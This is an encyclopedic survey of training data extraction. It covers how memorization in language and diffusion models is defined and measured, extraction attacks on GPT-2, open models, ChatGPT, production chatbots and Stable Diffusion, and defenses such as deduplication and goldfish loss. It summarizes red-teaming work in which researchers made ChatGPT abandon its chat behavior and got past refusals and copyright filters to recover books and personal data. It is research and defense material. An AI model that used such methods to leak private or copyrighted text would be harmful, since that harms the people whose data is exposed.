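# Training data extraction: recovering memorized text and images from generative models

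## What is training data extraction, and when does a reproduced passage prove memorization?

Training data extraction is the deliberate recovery of a generative model's training data by querying the model. Generative models are programs that produce text or images after training on large collections of them. Most of their output is new, but occasionally a language model reproduces a page of a novel or a stranger's phone number exactly as it appeared in a training document. Researchers call such output regurgitation, whether or not the user wanted it, and reserve "extraction" for cases where someone set out to cause it. People whose private details or copyrighted work are in the training data have an interest in how often this happens, and courts and data protection authorities have begun to ask what it implies about the contents of a model.

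Extraction depends on memorization, which means that a specific training example is encoded in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the model gives that example an unusually high probability. It is hard to judge what counts as unusually high, because a good language model also gives a high probability to plenty of predictable text that was never in its training data. A passage that matches the training data may therefore not be evidence of memorization, and much of the research is about distinguishing memorized text from text that is just easy to predict.

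### How a passage becomes probable

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to make this product larger for the documents in the collection. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to this task would be to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set.

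Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 verbatim passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Most researchers had assumed for years that large models did not memorize in this way because they showed little overfitting, meaning that their errors on training text were about as large as their errors on new text. GPT-2's training loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. But loss is averaged over millions of documents, so a few thousand passages with extreme probabilities hardly change it.

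An earlier experiment showed that memorization depends little on overfitting. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a tiny model of about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news, far more text than the model could store. They added one sentence containing a social security number and stopped training before the model overfit. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. In a related run, memorization of a planted number peaked at about the time the model predicted unseen text best, and declined once overfitting began.

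Extraction is easy to confuse with two related attacks. In membership inference, the attacker already has an example and works out whether it was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs something representative of the training data, such as a blurry face that a face-recognition system would accept as a particular person. Extraction recovers the training example itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) introduces data reconstruction as a general class of privacy attack in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For generative models, the taxonomy refers readers to a section on "information extraction", which covers training data extraction by name.

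### Definitions, from planted secrets to repeated sampling

The earliest measure works on secrets that the tester plants. In *The Secret Sharer*, the researchers inserted a "canary" into the training data, for example a sentence ending in a random nine-digit number, and afterwards ranked every number they might have inserted by the probability the trained model gave it. The exposure of the canary is

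exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible secrets and rank is the position of the true one, with 1 for the most probable. With nine digits there are a billion candidates, so exposure runs from 0 to about 30, and each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The team used the measure on Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion tool for email. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases and well out of an attacker's reach.

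Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, because exposure detects small increases in likelihood that never show up in generated text. However, a canary cannot show which real documents a model has memorized.

The 2020 GPT-2 study looked at real documents and added rarity to the definition of memorization. A string is *k*-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation and it appears in at most *k* training documents. The spelling of a common word meets this definition only for a very large *k*, so memorizing it is not a concern. A private phone number that appeared on only one web page meets it with *k* = 1. Taken literally, the definition counts every string as memorized, because the prompt could ask the model to repeat the string. The study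 acknowledges this problem and avoids it by using only short prompts.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gave the model the prefix, and checked whether it produced the exact suffix under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Later papers call memorization detected this way discoverable memorization. When developers release a model, they now often publish the share of tested passages that it completes.

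The test requires the training data, so it suits auditors better than attackers. Extractable memorization, by contrast, is what someone without the training data can recover by querying the model. The two can differ a lot, because an outsider will probably never find a passage that the model reproduces only when given an exact 100-token prefix.

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no result, but most public services pick each token partly at random and let users try again. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how many attempts it takes to extract a passage. If *q* is the probability of producing the exact suffix in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if that chance is at least *p*. Testers can calculate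 *q* without running any of the attempts, by feeding the model the known passage once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

If a model assigns probability 0.9 to each token of a 50-token suffix, greedy decoding always produces the suffix, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most probable one. A single random sample produces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance that it appears at least once is about 95% in 580 samples and about 99.4% in 1,000. The chance of extracting a given passage therefore depends on the decoding method and the number of samples.

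A test can also miss memorized text. Hayes and colleagues show a passage on which Pythia 12B, an open research model, matched the first 36 suffix tokens under greedy decoding but got the next one wrong because it ranked the true token second. Greedy decoding therefore never recovers the passage, while random sampling recovers it 16.2% of the time.

On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% with the 12-billion-parameter one. Unlimited sampling could extract at most 9.04% and 16.07%. A published greedy rate therefore understates what an attacker can extract with many attempts. It also overstates what an ordinary user is likely to see in a few attempts. For the smaller model, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reached the greedy rate only after more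 than 17 attempts per email.

*PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, has since included the measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that do not write from left to right. Counting near-verbatim matches, which differ from the original by no more than a small, stated amount, raises the measured risk further, because a model is at least as likely to produce the passage or a close variant as it is to produce the exact passage.

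### Model size, duplicates and prefix length

The best-known measurements of discoverable memorization come from the 2022 paper. Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models that are small by present standards, with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection. Carlini and colleagues drew roughly 500,000 passages of 50 to 500 tokens from the Pile, deliberately over-representing text that occurs in it many times, and had each model supply the last 50 tokens of each passage.

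"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" reports that a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of suffixes reproduced. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, across a range from 2 to 900. The models did reproduce passages with only a few copies, but rarely. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

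Larger models are better predictors in general, so the larger GPT-Neo models might have completed more passages without having memorized more. To check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different scrape of the web. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not complete a larger share. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

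Duplicates were over-sampled, so none of these percentages describes the Pile as a whole. Based on a uniformly random sample, the 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce an estimated 1% of the Pile at least.

In the same paper, the slopes hold within a model family but do not predict how much an unfamiliar model has memorized. T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, also memorized more as they grew, but far less overall. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a comparable GPT-Neo model. The effect of duplicates was also erratic for T5, partly because some heavily repeated sequences were mostly blank space. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed the mix of sources, and the paper could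 not establish which of these changes mattered.

Later work has mostly confirmed these trends. Hayes and colleagues found that extraction rates rise with model size and repetition, and that greedy decoding misses more extractable text when models are large or text is repeated. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also reports that memorization grows logarithmically with model size and the number of duplicates. Among passages with few copies, it found that models memorize structurally complex text less. With somewhat more copies, small models memorized complex text slightly more.

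### Telling memorization from predictability

The GPT-2 comparison was a rough control, and so was a similar check by Hayes and colleagues, who tried to generate spam emails that Pythia had not trained on. For 0.3% of the spam emails, the model had a 90% chance of generating the email within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The lower rate for spam is reassuring, but some of the gap could come from differences between spam and office correspondence. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the general rule that a valid procedure should find no extraction signal in text outside the training data, and that any procedure finding one produces false positives.

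*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this sanity check as its test for memorization, because reproducing a passage does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. When the researchers asked an instruction-following model to repeat passages back, it reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages from outside it.

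One published method searches for an optimized prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed success criterion, the method worked on both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

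Their remedy is to compare training passages with matched controls, which are passages of the same source, format and length that were not in the training data. The tester scores both sets by the same procedure and uses the control scores to set a threshold. With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. Another passage drawn the same way from outside the training data is equally likely to land at any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 5 in 5,001. Anything that raises scores for all text alike, including predictability, also raises the threshold.

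One experiment applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a base model (trained only to continue text) whose training data is public. It used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. Each test gave the model a 50-token prefix.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced (greedy) | False-positive floor from controls | Floor as a share of apparent extraction |
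|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

At 10 tokens, about 24% of the apparent extractions are false positives. The comparison cannot show which ones, but a study that tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization. The 5% in the second row is an overestimate because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

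Models reproduce short suffixes more often than long ones, but a short match is weaker evidence of memorization. When Cooper and colleagues scored passages by probability and held the false-positive rate to 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 2.64% of training passages counted as memorized with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes.

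Larger models still memorized more by this stricter measure, though the pattern was less consistent than in the 2022 results. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 had memorized 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38% of the passages. At 0.1%, the two larger models had both memorized 3.7%.

The test depends on its controls, which can fail in two ways. If they include text that was in the training data, the threshold ends up too high and the test misses real memorization. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls had this problem, and removing them raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. A poor match between the controls and the training passages is more worrying. If the controls are harder to predict, the threshold ends up too low and the true false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. For some works, such as Arthur Conan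 Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, no good match can exist because the author is dead and cannot write new ones to use as controls.

Cooper and colleagues also respond to researchers who distrust extraction altogether because models can complete text that was not in their training data. They argue that the studies behind this objection did not remove near-duplicates of training text from their supposedly unseen examples. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because the 10-token results show that models do complete some unseen text. The better response is to measure how often this happens and subtract that rate from the extraction rate.

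### Memorized, but too improbable to extract

A single book has no population of passages to sample, so the researchers paired each book with a later one by the same author. They scored every 50-token window of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and of his *The Secret of Secrets*, which was published after that data was collected. They did the same for three other authors. They removed the later books' quotations of older text, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* prequel, and used the highest remaining score as the threshold.

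The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a fifty-token passage can be evidence of memorization, because it is the product of fifty per-token probabilities with a geometric mean of about 0.38. The model did not sustain that average over fifty tokens anywhere in the author's new prose. One control book is still a weak basis for a threshold, and there is no false-positive rate. But the findings do not depend on the exact threshold, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeds one 100,000 times higher.

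At a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a 95% chance of extracting such a passage at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition, under which a passage is extractably memorized only if it meets the matched threshold and a fixed procedure will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition verbatim and 18.7% near-verbatim, allowing up to five token edits.

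Whether a passage counts as extractable also depends on the search method. A systematic search that tracks many promising continuations at once, using about as much compute per passage as 20 ordinary samples, recovered some text that random sampling would not reach in 100,000 attempts. That text made up 1.8% of the novel counting verbatim matches and 2.3% counting near-verbatim matches.

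## How has training data been recovered, and how much came out?

An outsider who tries to extract training data must get the model to produce memorized text and then recognize that text among its other output. In the first large experiment, researchers checked the output by hand, which kept the number of matches in the hundreds. Automatic matching later raised the number to millions of short strings, and recent work has tried to extract whole books.

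### GPT-2: hundreds of passages, checked by hand

In the GPT-2 attack, Carlini and colleagues could submit text to the model and read its output and probabilities, but they could not see the training data. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For a third of the samples, they prompted the model with five to ten tokens from a web page. They generated the rest without a prompt, at two levels of randomness.

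Ranking the samples by probability alone worked badly because software licenses, other boilerplate and repetitive phrases filled the top of the list. The researchers therefore looked for samples to which GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than expected from a second measure. One such measure was the probability given by a smaller GPT-2 model, which has less capacity to memorize. Another was how well zlib, a common file-compression program, could compress the sample. Zlib shrinks repetitive text very well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can hardly compress is a good candidate for memorization.

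The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, then picked 100 samples from near the top of each of the 18 rankings. They searched the web for exact matches to these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI then checked them against the training data. About a third were memorized, including 604 different passages. The best configuration prompted the model with snippets of web text and ranked the output using zlib compression, and 67% of its candidates were memorized. When the model generated text without a prompt and the output was ranked by probability alone, only 9% or 3% of candidates were memorized, depending on how the text was sampled.

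Much of the extracted text was harmless and public, such as news, error logs and license terms. But 46 passages named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another listed the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document. Some passages had since disappeared from the web pages they came from. The model also combined unrelated memorized text, in one case reproducing a news report of a real murder but naming a victim of a different crime as the killer.

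The 604 passages are a very loose lower bound, since nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples. The researchers took whatever text the model produced, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could look up a chosen person. None of the 273 passages found with web snippets came out reliably when the team reused the snippet, but nearly all did when the model received the whole text that preceded the passage.

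### Open models: matching by machine

By one later estimate, the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the training set, while tests of discoverable memorization typically find about 1%. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this gap arose because attacks without access to the training data were very weak, or because they were already producing plenty of memorized text that nobody had recognized.

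They started with nine open models whose training data is public, and prompted them with random five-token strings from Wikipedia. Each model generated a billion tokens, and a program looked up the output in a sorted index of the training set. A match had to be at least 50 tokens long and identical to the training text. To choose that length, the team had checked for overlap between recent news articles and older web text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

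Between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to such matches. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different matching 50-token strings, so the old attack had been working much better than anyone could verify. The counts kept rising with more queries, and after 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo 6B had produced more than 30 million different matching strings.

Most of the text that GPT-Neo 6B was known to have memorized did not come out. An earlier study had identified 5,010 passages that the model completes when given the true prefix. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens and recovered 1,799 of these passages, about 36%. They also recovered 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, probably because it used greedy decoding. Discoverable memorization, which the prefix test measures, is therefore a useful guide to what an attacker can extract, but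 not a strict upper limit.

For models with undisclosed training data, the researchers built a 9-terabyte substitute from four large public text collections. Output that matches the substitute is strong evidence of memorization, but a model may also reproduce training text that the substitute lacks, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Mistral 7B produced matching text more than seven times as often as Falcon 7B, and some of that gap could reflect how closely each model's training data resembled the substitute.

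### ChatGPT: over 10,000 examples for $200

The team initially extracted much less from ChatGPT. They tried an adapted version of the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind the chatbot at the time, and only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a match. The researchers then found a way to make the model depart from its chat behavior and write like a base model. This flaw appeared to be specific to gpt-3.5-turbo, and they disclosed it to OpenAI 90 days before publication.

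With $200 of queries, researchers recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems, code and bibliographies. Several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, exceeded 4,000. The automatic check, which compared outputs with a 9-terabyte collection of text, probably missed about half of the memorized outputs. Among 494 outputs, it identified 70 as memorized, while searching the web by hand identified 150.

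An attacker with a larger budget could extract more, but it is uncertain how much. A standard statistical method gives an estimate of at least 1.5 million different 50-token strings, but the same method badly underestimated how much could be extracted from GPT-Neo when it had too little data. The researchers guess that the total is in the hundreds of millions, assuming ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo's.

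In a further experiment, the team took the 1,000 longest examples they had recovered and prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with the true preceding text. It completed the last 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, although it had already produced all of these passages. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format, completed 75%. In an audit, a chat model may therefore score low on the standard test only because chat training has hidden the memorized text.

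### How much of it is personal data?

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal information and checked whether what they found appeared in the 9-terabyte collection. By this measure, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. They defined personal information broadly, counting names, birthdays, social media handles and web addresses as well as phone numbers and home addresses. The outputs came from a model under attack, so the percentage doesn't show how often ordinary users saw such details.

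In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) measured leakage by type of data. They collected web passages that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, gave seven open models the 200 tokens before each item, and counted exact completions. GPT-J 6B, which Nasr's team called GPT-Neo 6B, leaked 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15%), 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (17%) and 1,020 of 9,005 handles (11%).

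They then translated the prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. With Italian prompts, Meta's multilingual Llama 3.2 3B produced 91% as many correct handles as with the English originals, but only 58% as many email addresses and 27% as many phone numbers. For GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English, the figures were 44%, 16% and 3%. Rewording a prompt in English reduced correct output more than faithful translation did for the multilingual models, with correct handles and email addresses falling to between a quarter and a third of the original count.

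Nazare and colleagues conclude that memorized personal data can leak across languages. The phone numbers are the best evidence for this, because a model has little chance of guessing a whole number. It can sometimes guess a handle or an email address from a name earlier in the prompt, in any language, so some of the high transfer rate for handles may be inference rather than memory. The tests also measure discoverable memorization, so an attacker without the training text would probably find less.

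### Books from open-weight models

Average extraction rates are a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization of each of 200 books by 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training.

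The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they calculated the probability that the model would follow a 50-token prefix with the exact 50-token suffix from the book, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage. As a control, they ran the procedure on four books published after the models' training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

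Most models had memorized very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books, and on average it had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. Yet its coverage was nearly complete for George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. With a much stricter threshold, a probability of at least 50%, its coverage of *Harry Potter* was still 43%.

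Popular books were the most extractable, probably because they are widely copied and quoted on the web. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had about 4% and 6%. Prompt length affects the results too. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grew from 50 to 800 tokens. The 200 books cannot be used to estimate extraction for Books3 as a whole, because the team chose half of them deliberately, including well-known titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

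The coverage test supplies the true text before every passage, so high coverage does not mean that a user can obtain the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its opening. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter, then fed it only its own output, apart from a chapter heading they added whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced nearly the whole 304-page book. Its output scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

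The researchers call this an extreme case, though it is not the only one. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with models in the Llama 3 70B family. They could not do this for every book, and they also found that extraction rates rise with popularity.

### Books from production models

Production models are harder targets because users cannot control how the model picks its tokens and the companies add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four production models in August and September 2025. They gave the model a short passage from the beginning of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused or reached an ending, or the allotted queries ran out.

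Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, almost exact passages and in the right order. A program first finds runs of identical words, then joins neighboring runs separated by only a few differing words. It discards every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words and divides the number of remaining matching words by the length of the book. Close paraphrases don't count, and text in the wrong order may not, so the measure tends to understate what the model reproduced.

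These are the results for the first Harry Potter book, from the most successful run with each model:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

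Claude and GPT-4.1 refused the initial request and continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, which took about 20 times as many attempts with GPT-4.1 as with Claude. Gemini and Grok complied directly, although Gemini's copyright filter interrupted early runs until the researchers adjusted their approach.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually good target. The team tried 13 books, most of which they picked because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, yet most experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, and two that are out of copyright in the United States, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue it.

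Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and explicitly decline to compare them, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these percentages may not hold for them.

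### Images

Exact matching works poorly for images, because two images can look identical even when nearly every pixel differs slightly. Most image generators of this period are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text description. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on captioned images from the web.

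For "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023), researchers took the captions of Stable Diffusion's 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. The same caption normally produces a different picture each time, so a cluster of near-identical outputs suggests memorization. The researchers looked for captions with at least ten such outputs and compared those outputs with the training images. They counted 94 copies using a strict limit on pixel differences, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. Many were photographs of people.

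About one caption in 3,200 yielded a training image, even though the researchers used real training captions and targeted the images most likely to be memorized. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 copies in the training data. But the team also tried 500 images that were unusual for the dataset of Imagen, a Google model, and recovered three that occurred only once, so duplication is not strictly necessary.

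Looser definitions of copying give higher rates. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli and colleagues generated images from 9,000 randomly chosen training captions and used copy-detection software to compare them with 12 million training images. About 1.9% of the outputs were strongly similar to a training image. This measure also counts a copied object or background in an otherwise new picture. In a follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), the same group found that captions matter about as much as duplicate images. Models trained with captions often copied, but this copying often disappeared when the captions were left out of training.

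Training time also affects how much a model memorizes. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model begins to produce good images at one point in training and begins to memorize at a later one. Enlarging the training set did not change the first point but delayed the second in proportion to the number of images. A developer with a large dataset therefore has a long time to stop training before widespread memorization begins. This may be why Stable Diffusion copied so few of its training images, though the experiments used much smaller models. Heavily duplicated images can also be memorized well before the rest.

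## Which defenses reduce extraction, and by how much?

Developers can try to prevent extraction by changing the training data, the training procedure, the finished model or its output. Changing the data or the procedure leaves less memorized text in the model but requires training a new one. Changing the finished model or its output takes less compute but tends to hide memorized text without removing it, as the experiments on ChatGPT and on whole books showed for chat tuning and refusals.

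### Removing duplicates from the training data

Since repetition increases memorization, an obvious defense is to delete extra copies of the same text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found many such copies in standard datasets. One 61-word sentence of wedding marketing appeared 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had already removed some duplicates.

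The team developed two methods for removing duplicated text. The first builds a sorted index of the text starting at every position in the dataset. Copies of a passage end up next to each other in the index, so a single pass finds every repeated string of at least 50 tokens, and the program deletes the extra copies. The second method removes whole documents that are nearly identical, such as travel advertisements that differ only in the names of the cities. It looks for documents that share most of their five-token sequences, then checks how many edits would turn one into the other.

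Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and one on a version with repeated strings removed. They then generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.926% of the output tokens belonged to 50-token strings copied from it. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this to 0.189%, and removing repeated strings reduced it to 0.138%. Neither method made the models worse overall at predicting new text.

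Deduplication is less effective for heavily copied text. When Carlini and colleagues tested the same models with true prefixes in 2022, deduplication cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for text with fewer than 35 copies in the original dataset, but it did not help with text that had more than about 100. They suspect that deduplication always misses some variants of such text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that these variants still contribute to memorization. The researchers planted ten copies of a sequence in the training data and measured memorization with a membership inference test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only from 0.90 to 0.87. If the changes are evenly spaced, the copies no longer share a run of 50 tokens, so the exact-match method misses them.

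### The Pythia comparison

The Pythia models offer a second test of deduplication, with a much less encouraging result. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents, which was about a third smaller. Nasr and colleagues included two of these pairs in their attack on open models:

| Model | Output tokens in memorized strings | Different 50-token strings found | Estimated total of such strings |
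|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

The models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text at a higher rate than those trained on the original data. The estimated total amount of memorized text was 5% lower for the smaller model and unchanged for the larger one. Nasr and colleagues attribute the small effect on the total to coarse deduplication, but they do not explain the higher rate.

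Coarse deduplication is a plausible cause, because removing only whole duplicate documents leaves behind licenses and quotations that recur in otherwise different documents. But Lee's team also removed only whole documents in one version, and memorized output still fell tenfold. C4's creators had already deleted repeated paragraphs, so fewer such passages may have remained.

The number of passes through the data also differed. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 passes through the smaller, deduplicated dataset and less than one through the full Pile. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that the deduplicated models had memorized only slightly less when tested with true prefixes, and suggested that the extra half pass had offset the benefit of deduplication. The extra training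 probably explains part of the result. In Lee's experiment, a second pass raised the rate for the model without near-duplicates from 0.189% to 0.264%, but this was still far below the 1.571% of the model trained on the original data.

Lee and colleagues report that more than 5% of the tokens in a set of GPT-Neo 1.3B outputs were memorized, while Nasr's team measured 0.16% for the same model with different prompts and a filter against repetitive text, so the two attacks are hard to compare. The tenfold reduction that Lee's team got from deduplication therefore may not carry over to other datasets or attacks. Deduplication also doesn't remove a password or medical record that occurs only once, so developers have to keep these out of the data by other means.

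### Leaving tokens out of the training loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, changed the training procedure instead. Ordinary training penalizes the model for every token it predicts poorly. Their "goldfish loss" ignores one token in every *k* on average, often one in four:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model still uses the ignored tokens as context, but it never learns to predict them in that passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each ignored token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

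Small uncertainties about each token compound over a long passage. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens exactly 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token and each guess is right 95% of the time, that rate falls to 1%.

The loss must ignore the same tokens in every copy of a passage, since otherwise the model would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding 13 tokens to determine whether the loss includes the next one. In an extreme test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them verbatim with standard training and none with the goldfish loss at *k* = 4. In a more realistic run, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training text. With *k* = 3 or 4, the model's completions resembled the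 originals about as closely as those of a model that had never seen the passages.

The goldfish loss also works on larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), ignoring half the tokens reduced exact matches to about the level of unseen text for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Matches rose slightly at 405 billion, probably because that model had already memorized some of the Wikipedia text during earlier training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports strong protection with only 2% of tokens ignored. After 128 exposures to a text, a standard 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on a measure of overlap for most test passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

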